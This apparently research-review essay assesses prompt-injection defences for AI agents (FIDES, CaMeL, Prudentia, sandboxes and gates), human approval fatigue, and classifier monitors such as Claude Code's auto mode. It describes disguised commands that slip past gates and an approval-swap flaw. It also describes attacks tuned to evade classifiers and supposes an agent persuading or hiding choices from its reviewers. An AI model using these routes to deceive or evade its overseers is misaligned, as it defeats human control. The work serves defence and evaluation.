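| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The average completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, falls from about 82% for the ordinary agent to 41% once it has to obey the policies. FIDES raises it to 52%.

Banking and Slack lost the most, about 46 percentage points each. Over 40% of their tasks are data dependent, including the banking tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file. A better model would not complete the data-dependent tasks, because FIDES is meant to block them.

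Other losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes. It confused variable names, and in one Slack task it listed the channels although the user had already named the right one. This brought untrusted data into its context, so it lost access to the tools it needed. In the travel tasks, the policies allow many tools even after the agent has read untrusted data, so hiding the data brought little benefit and gave GPT-4o more chances to make mistakes. When Costa and colleagues switched to o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's score on travel rose from 41% to 68%. The 2025 figures are therefore outdated, because they combine lasting losses caused by the design with the mistakes of a model that developers have since replaced.

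### CaMeL in 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports, based on the original papers, that deterministic defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The more recent *APEX* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tests CaMeL and other defences with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo and part of ASB. ASB is a second benchmark that gives the agent attack tools alongside the tools it needs for its task.

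| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success | ASB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.66% | 17.01% | 59.80% |
| CaMeL | 76.29% | 1.11% | 13.77% |
| Spotlighting | 94.85% | 0.16% | 51.13% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 107 to 7 out of 629. It completed 74 of the 97 tasks, compared with 86 for the undefended agent, but during attacks it completed slightly more of the users' tasks than that agent. On ASB, it matched the undefended agent's benign score. CaMeL therefore lost much less utility than the 2025 results for FIDES would suggest, though the model and the design both differ.

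Spotlighting only marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. It offers no guarantees, but it beat CaMeL on both measures on AgentDojo. On ASB, about half of the attacks succeeded against it. Most likely, AgentDojo's standard attacks have become too weak to distinguish a firm limit from a fragile one, so a low score on AgentDojo alone is no longer strong evidence that a defence works.

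CaMeL's 13.77% on ASB needs careful interpretation because it depends on the policies and on how the researchers set up the system. People who test a competitor's system have less reason to tune it than its developers do. The researchers also tried attacks that a program had repeatedly rewritten to make them more effective. On a subset of ASB, the rewriting raised attack success from 41.00% to 86.25% with no defence and from 10.75% to 26.25% with CaMeL.

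### Counting the approvals a secure agent needs

A task that fails because a policy blocked a call might succeed if a person could approve the call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that most evaluations are unfair to secure agents because they allow no human approvals, yet compare the secure agent with an undefended one that makes consequential calls freely. In practice, undefended agents depend on people too, since coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before making many of those calls.

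The paper therefore counts approvals. Let $v(\tau)$ be the number of tool calls in a run $\tau$ that the policy does not allow automatically. For $n$ tasks, the completion rate with at most $k$ approvals per task is

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \tau_i \text{ completes task } i \text{ and } v(\tau_i)\le k \,\}\bigr|.$$

A second measure, the human-in-the-loop load, adds up $v(\tau)$ over all the tasks that the agent completed. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the results were:

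| Agent | Completed, unlimited approvals | Completed, no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia, the paper's new agent, keeps FIDES's enforcement but shows the planner the labels and policies. Before revealing hidden data, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make next. Prudentia completed as many tasks without approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals, so the limit no longer reduced utility much for these tasks and this model. The gain depends on a strong planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3%.

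Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. This saves effort, but each approval covers more. If a fraudster adds an eleventh item and the user misses it just once, when endorsing the email, that item is trusted along with everything else in it.

The experiment did not test that risk. It counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones. The total also covers only completed tasks, so failing tasks can lower an agent's total. FIDES needed 7.8 approvals with GPT-4o but completed only 56.3% of its tasks.

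Constrained agents now fail fewer tasks but need more computing. With GPT-4o, FIDES used about 7,700 input tokens per banking task and Prudentia about 22,600, compared with roughly 1,000 for an ordinary agent with the same policies. Across the four environments, FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as the ordinary agent, and Prudentia 3.8 to 10 times as much. These are rough estimates from logs, and nobody had yet tried to reduce the cost. The most expensive combination cost about 6 cents per task, which is unlikely to deter a company that pays a clerk to check invoices.

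On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia resisted every attack and needed no approvals. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent from its task in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. But WASP's user tasks consist of posting a comment or upvoting a post. The agent never has to read untrusted text to decide what to do, so the conditions are close to ideal for this kind of design.

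### Testing what happens to a dangerous command

AgentDojo's attacks all arrive through data. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instead assumes that the agent is already trying to run something dangerous, whether or not an injection caused it. The design divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate allows it, denies it or asks for approval, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. An approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once.

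Jing wrote 313 test cases for this system:

- 54 ordinary operations that it should allow;
- 74 openly dangerous ones, such as deleting a protected file;
- 122 disguised attacks, which might reach the same file through an abbreviated file name or a Python script;
- 31 attempts to change an action after approval or to misuse an approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file.

He ran them against eight variants of the system, which mostly add protections step by step. The main attack figures cover 117 of the 122 disguised attacks, because the other five could never have run.

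| Variant | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary operations denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with a final check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A variant that accepted only structured requests permitted 22.2% of attacks, but only 18 of them could be tested on it, so this figure is not comparable with the others.

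The last step in the table changes only the sandbox, and it cuts the permitted attacks from 36 to 9. Unlike a sandbox, a gate that reads commands has to recognise every way of writing the same operation. Checking the file's bytes made no difference to disguised attacks, but it raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

The sandbox also caused all six denials among the 54 operations. For example, the gate allowed work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed changes only in the agent's working directory. Some of these denials could be avoided if the two followed the same rules. The "false allow" rate is less prominent but more worrying. Even with the sandbox, the full system had a rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations.

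If the gate asks for human approval, Jing counts the action as executed because he assumes the agent might approve its own request. These figures are therefore harsher than they look, since they exclude any protection a human reviewer might provide.

The same rule affects his test of limits that exist only in a prompt. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 cases five times. Across the three models, 94.7% of the disguised attacks succeeded. But the test counted a request for approval as letting the attack through, even though the prompt required such requests. Under this rule, GPT-6 Astra permitted every disguised attack, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its decisions. An attentive person would have stopped some of those attacks, so 94.7% is best read as the success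 rate without a human reviewer.

The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, each model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. The gate always gives the same answer for a given command and policy, whichever model proposed the command.

### Four defects and a modelled sandbox

Testing uncovered four defects in Jing's software that design review had missed. Two of them violated the guarantee that an approval covers one exact action. At first, the approval applied to the description of an action rather than the file that would run, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and execute something else. In two of seven tests, this deleted a decoy file. An agent could also reuse an old approval. The proofs about call approval assume that neither is possible.

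The third defect was an undefined variable that made two kinds of request always fail. This made the system look stricter, and overall scores did not reveal that part of it was broken. The fourth caused the log to lose 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Jing fixed all four. The defects are good evidence that a sound design can have faulty code, but he found them in a system he built and tested himself.

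The 7.7% figure is weaker evidence because it comes from a program that predicts how the sandbox would behave. Jing did not run every command in the real sandbox. When he ran 94 of the disguised attacks there, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) took effect. None of the five attacks that the program predicted would succeed were among the five that did, even though the two rates are close. For those 66 attacks, the program predicted a rate of only 3.0%.

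The real sandbox also had a flaw that the program did not include. It stopped the agent from writing outside its workspace, but blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. One command deleted a decoy on another drive without any warning.

A direct comparison gives better support for the sandbox. Jing ran 88 attacks with and without it, and 45 of those it blocked took effect when he removed it. No attack took effect only with the sandbox in place. In his first attempt, two commands escaped the test area through a network path and deleted a protected file from the live system. He then restored the file.

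The study is a preprint that covers one Windows computer, and its single author also wrote the system, its policy and the test cases. It gives good reason to think that a sandbox catches commands that a gate misses, but the exact rates may differ on another installation.

### Whether trained resistance is enough

Developers could instead train the model to ignore injections, without limiting what the agent can do. The best recent evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times on versions of the products available on 17 July 2026. The attacks tried to make coding agents leak sensitive data, commit fraud or help steal passwords.

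With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. That is two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the three Claude models named in the results. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with full access, succeeded 19.03% of the time. When a second model checked actions, the success rate was zero for each Claude model and 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

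If these rates held in real use, many companies could reasonably decide that architectural limits aren't worth the trouble. In the *APEX* test, CaMeL lost 12 of 97 tasks to prevent attacks that succeeded 17% of the time. Preventing attacks that succeed less than 0.1% of the time is worth much less, at least when a successful attack would do little damage.

But Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. Let $s(a, M)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against model $M$, and let $a^*$ be the attack that worked best on Opus 4.7. For any newer model $M$,

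$$s(a^*, M) \;\le\; \max_a\, s(a, M).$$

Attacks developed on Opus 4.7 rarely work on its successors, but the test did not measure how the successors would fare against attacks developed on them. A determined attacker could find more effective attacks by trying them on the newer model itself. The same goes for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test cannot show which company's model is harder to attack when the attacker targets it directly.

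*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve defences that offered no firm guarantee. Those results predate the models that Trajectory Labs tested, and newer training may have made such attacks much harder. A targeted test of the newest models would be more informative than either study.

The comparison also calls for caution for two reasons. Trajectory Labs used its own connection between both agents and the browser, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

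A small rate can still matter to a company that receives many attacks. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.0009, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.0009)^{1000} \approx 59\%.$$

Attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again. The two successes may have come from a single scenario that an attacker could repeat, or from rare bad luck, and the average doesn't show which.

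Resistance to injections does not stop an agent from making an unwanted payment out of overeagerness or by mistake, but removing its payment tool does. Developers can use both methods, since a model's resistance to attacks does not weaken a fixed limit.

### From a test set to a company's mailbox

A company cannot use an attack success rate alone to estimate how many losses to expect. Each of AgentDojo's 629 security cases contains an attack, while a real mailbox might receive one a day or one a year.

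The loss of utility measured on a benchmark is just as hard to apply elsewhere, because it depends on the mix of tasks. Only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks depend on what the agent reads, but nearly 44% of its banking tasks do. A company that wants its agent to pay bills from emailed instructions may lose far more than the average, while one that only forwards messages may lose almost nothing. A company would have to sort its own tasks this way to estimate its loss.

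AgentDojo does not cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in one long session. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection in such a session could tell the agent to wait until a later task provides the tool that the attack needs. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, has longer workflows and includes helpful instructions from third parties. It is a harder test for a design with a fixed plan, because an agent that ignores every outside instruction can no longer complete the task. For instance, the agent may be right to follow a supplier's request to quote a new order number.

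A simulated environment also builds in many assumptions that can fail in deployment. In AgentDojo, an agent can act only through the tools the researchers supplied, so a test will not reveal that a company's chat window loads images from any address or that an old password still works. Jing found the flaw in his sandbox only when he ran commands on a real system.

The tests also replace the human reviewer with a fixed rule. The approval counts for Prudentia assume the reviewer always decides correctly, and Jing assumes every request is approved. A clerk who checks payments all day will perform somewhere between these two extremes, but the benchmarks don't measure where.

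## Experiments on people who review what an AI proposes

Experiments suggest that many reviewers are closer to approving everything than to catching every mistake. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard evidence against it. Another is approval fatigue, which sets in when people get so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Both could affect the clerk who checks the drafting assistant's payments.

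### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how well people review an AI agent's commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and approve or reject its commands. The testers knew it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not that the subject was their approvals. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving that command did not run it, because only the text on the screen had changed.

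Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier, the second model that can replace the human approver, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. People who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for some of the drop. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

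Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. The testers had little to lose, since none of the code was theirs, and a developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic gives no figures from this experiment for how many harmless commands either side rejected, so the comparison covers only how well each side caught harmful ones.

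These limits make the 13.6% catch rate a poor estimate for any particular workplace, but it is so low that the general finding is hard to dismiss. Even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still approve more than half of them.

### From a catch rate to a number of failures

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. This rate is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If a reviewer catches a share $c$ of the dangerous actions, the expected number that pass is

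$$10\,(1-c).$$

| Check | Catch rate | Dangerous actions that pass, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 9.5 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Tester early in a session | about 17% | 8.3 |
| Classifier | 89% | 1.1 |
| No tool for the action | does not apply | 0 of the kind that need the tool |

The classifier's average of 1.1 still leaves a considerable chance of harm. If it judged each action independently, the probability that at least one of the ten would pass would be $1-0.89^{10}$, or about 69%. If the agent lacks the tool, none can pass, provided it has no other way to produce the same effect. But leaving out the tool doesn't prevent dangers that don't involve it. The drafting assistant can still present the clerk with a fraudster's invoice, and the chance that the company pays it then depends on the clerk's catch rate.

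Reviewers also get into the habit of approving actions because dangerous ones are rare. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. A reviewer may go weeks without any sign that reading the prompts is worth the effort.

### Lessons from older automation

Researchers studied people supervising machines long before language models existed, mostly with simulated aircraft and industrial controls. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 such experiments. It used Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of automation, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages or did more within a stage. Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised the meta-analysis in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

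The meta-analysis measured effects with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. More automation was correlated with better performance while it worked ($\tau = 0.51$) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over ($\tau = -0.34$). Both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the experiments that compared automation that helps with analysis and automation that helps choose an action. The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, so its direction is more credible than its size.

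This suggests that the drafting assistant, instead of filling in the payment, could show the clerk the invoice beside the purchase order, point out any differences and leave the amount blank. The clerk would then have to work out what to pay, which takes longer but makes it harder to approve a payment without thinking.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings carry over to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments tested people other than students, and those four showed few of the predicted effects. When they tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation improved the operators' awareness of the situation and did not change their routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple work, and checking invoices is probably closer to that than running a reactor. The meta-analysis also supports the worry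 about reviewers only indirectly, because a breakdown that forces someone to take over is easier to notice than a wrong proposal that looks like all the others.

### Reviewing a plan, then each step

Having people review an agent's plan before it starts can spare them a long series of prompts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote step-by-step plans for six simulated tasks, which included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Half the participants could edit the plans, and half, assigned independently, could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out. One of the four resulting groups could do neither.

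Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Those who had to use the plan as written distrusted the flawed ones only 3% to 21% of the time, depending on the task and group, and trusted the good ones 81% to 97% of the time. Most people trusted whatever plan they saw, and being able to edit it did not make their trust more accurate.

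Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits lowered the average quality of each of the three good plans, from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing did help with a flawed currency plan that put two transactions into one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so without edits the second transaction never happened and nobody got a correct result. When participants could edit the plan, 10% to 13% got a correct result.

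Checking each action helped on one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who used the plan as written, the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when they could correct the agent's actions. Across all six tasks, the group with no control got 54% right and the group with control over both stages got 56%, a difference too small to mean much. Control over both stages made the work more demanding.

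GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably write better plans. That would prevent some of the failures but might make the remaining flaws harder to see. Participants earned only £0.05 extra for each good plan and each correct result. The company's clerk has more at stake, and knows more about invoices than the participants knew about the simulated bank.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar gap between checking work and finding its defects. Its 36 participants oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible error. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task while their success at finding defects varied a great deal, so their confidence was a poor guide to which code was safe to use.

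Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describes a shortcut that could lead to such misses. Developers who struggled to review an agent's code sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests check only the cases that someone thought of, and when the agent writes the tests too, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake. The clerk could make the same error by relying on a green tick that shows the invoice total adds up, because the total on a forged invoice can add up too.

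Dhanorkar also found that developers do much of their oversight before anything goes wrong. They set limits in advance and plan the work with the agent. They also watch it live and check the result afterwards. An experiment that measures only the click on "approve" therefore misses part of what people contribute.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 in which the reviewers were experts rather than paid testers. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted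 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first choice of diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

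If the scores average all six cases and the errors lowered performance only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been even larger.

The trial was small and used invented cases. It had no group working without ChatGPT, so it compared good advice with bad advice and could not show whether physicians would do better with no advice. Still, these reviewers had time, relevant expertise and training in this problem, and they were free to ignore the recommendations.

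Experience seems to help reviewers resist an AI's wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

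Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than people would tolerate from a real product. Errors in a real product would be rarer, which might make them harder to spot, but they would also do less damage in total.

### When the system argues for its proposal

In these experiments, nobody had built the AI to persuade the reviewer. An agent that writes a justification for each proposal could use it to persuade, either because training rewarded the agent for getting approvals or because it has a goal of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are when instructed to persuade. Its four preregistered experiments compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

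In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters and canvassers were competing for cash prizes. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

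Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

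The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up ($r = 0.05$). A reviewer who relies on a sense that something is off may therefore not notice a false statement in a fluent justification.

In the conversations that the researchers followed up, the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. This decline is reassuring about elections but offers little help to a clerk, who decides on a payment within minutes of reading the justification and cannot easily reverse it.

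Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might use persuasion on the people who audit it, but they did not test this. Changing a stranger's view of a policy is quite different from getting an accountant to approve an invoice, because the accountant has documents to check and a professional duty to check them. The study shows that AI can persuade people, but it does not show that agents use this ability on their reviewers. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to keep an agent's justifications short or to show the reviewer only the proposed action and the source documents.

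### Better conditions for reviewers

One response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's usage records give this some support, since people push back on whole plans far more often than on single commands. But in the tester study, even people who saw the dangerous command early caught it only about one time in six. If every reviewer stayed that alert, 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions would still pass. Asking less often helps most when it also changes how reviewers check each request, for example by giving the clerk one batch of payments a day and an hour to compare them with the orders.

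When people review more of an agent's work at once, each decision also covers more that they could miss. Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw the entire plan and usually trusted it when it was flawed. A plan may also leave out choices that the agent makes later. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent never showed its user and locate the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions that the agent made because the request was incomplete, and departures from what the user asked for. For example, an invoice assistant might assume that two similar company names belong to the same supplier, and that assumption could matter more than anything in the plan.

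When a clerk approves an exact preview, as in call approval, the agent can't swap in a different payment afterwards. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command while looking at its text, so a preview also has to show why an action might be wrong. For example, "Pay €1,900 to this account, which differs from the one used for the last 14 payments to this supplier" gives the clerk a reason to stop that "Pay €1,900 to this account" does not.

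A second trial with physicians supports this kind of help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The true benefit could therefore be small, and the trial can't show whether the benchmark information or the traffic light produced it. It does show that the way a recommendation is presented can make human review more effective.

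Time and authority are harder to assess. The physicians in the first trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and full control over the diagnosis, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The study by He and colleagues varied how much control people had, but on average the groups with more control judged the plans no more accurately. A clerk who holds up urgent payments may also face complaints from suppliers and managers, and a laboratory study would miss that pressure. Giving the clerk time and the right to say no is sensible, but these studies cannot show how much it would help in a real office.

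### A model in the reviewer's place

A model does not tire as a person does, and in the tester study the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. Anthropic also designed the classifier so that the agent cannot argue that a risky action is fine. As Anthropic explained in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations. It doesn't receive tool results either, so instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. A separate probe scans those results for attempts to hijack the agent.

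The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the miss rate on the 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

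With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on those. It missed a smaller share (11%) of the August study's commands, which Anthropic had chosen to be clearly dangerous, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

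Deliberate attacks expose other weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though an attacker who can keep trying will look for the attacks that the classifier still misses.

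Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the tester study but is weaker evidence, partly because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been working on different things. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall even if it prevented no harmful actions. Finally, a model graded the sessions.

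Using a person and a model together adds less than one might expect. In the tester study, the classifier and the testers both stopped the same 137 commands. The classifier alone stopped another 800, the testers alone stopped another 6, and 110 got past both. The testers therefore caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. Perhaps the commands that fooled the classifier also looked the most harmless.

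The order of the checks matters too. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would flag about 9 of them and 40 harmless ones, given the error rates from Anthropic's tests. A person who reviewed only those 49 would see a dangerous action almost one time in five instead of one time in a thousand, and would have far more reason to concentrate. But if that person could overrule the classifier and was no more careful than the average tester, they would still approve nearly 8 of the 9 dangerous actions. The benefit of this order therefore depends heavily on whether people take flagged actions more seriously, and the traffic-light trial offers some hope that they do.

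People still bring knowledge and preferences that a classifier lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) says that human oversight adds the user's context, preferences and expertise, as well as fixing errors. For example, a clerk may know that a supplier is in a legal dispute with the company and should not be paid this month. Unless someone has recorded this where the classifier can read it, the payment looks ordinary. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and says its classifier does not replace careful human review of them. The tester study did not measure how many dangerous commands a careful reviewer would catch.

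## Usage records: how limits are set and loosened

In an experiment, the researchers decide which actions a reviewer sees, but people at work can change this themselves by approving a whole class of commands in advance or switching the prompts off. Anthropic's records for Claude Code show in detail how often they do this. Most of the figures come from the August 2026 post that also reported the tester study, and here too the company has an interest in making manual approval look bad.

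### Approving 97% of prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, it reported 93%. Neither post gives a sample size or defines the approval rate, so the apparent rise may not be real.

Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone can't show it. Let $d$ be the share of commands that are dangerous, $c$ the share of those that users catch, and $f$ the share of harmless commands that they reject anyway, perhaps because they want a different approach. The approval rate is then

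$$A = (1-d)(1-f) + d(1-c).$$

If one command in a thousand is dangerous and $f$ is 3%, the approval rate is 96.9% when users catch every dangerous command and 97.0% when they catch none. The approval rate therefore barely depends on how many dangerous commands users catch. The study of 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention, because its researchers knew which command was dangerous.

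Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a different approach. Prompts to approve single commands are also far more common than plans, and Anthropic says they can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A developer who rejects 3% of 100 prompts rejects three, about as many as one who rejects 39% of eight plans. The records don't show whether the rejected plans were the bad ones.

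### Allow-rules and bypasses

To avoid repeated prompts, a user can write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that approves certain commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom.

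If those figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to permit arbitrary code. If they are instead shares of the users who wrote rules, about a quarter of users wrote one that broad.

Such a rule can undo a limit without anyone intending it. Suppose the invoice company builds its assistant on Claude Code, and the assistant runs a Python script every morning to add up the day's bills. The clerk gets tired of approving the script and allows all Python programs. If the assistant can also find a bank login, it can now write and run a program that makes a payment without asking the clerk for approval.

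Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A single click for a harmless command is enough to count, so this figure is less worrying than it sounds. The share of interactive sessions that start with the checks bypassed, 25%, is more informative. Some of those sessions may run in a sandbox or on a disposable machine, where bypassing the checks can be reasonable, but the records don't separate them from sessions on a developer's own computer.

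### From the user's approval to a classifier's

Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called that default "purposefully conservative" and introduced auto mode, which became the default for many users within five months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Team subscribers can turn on auto mode as a research preview |
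| 10 July | All Claude Code users can turn it on |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode, unless someone has fixed a different default; Enterprise and API customers still have to opt in |
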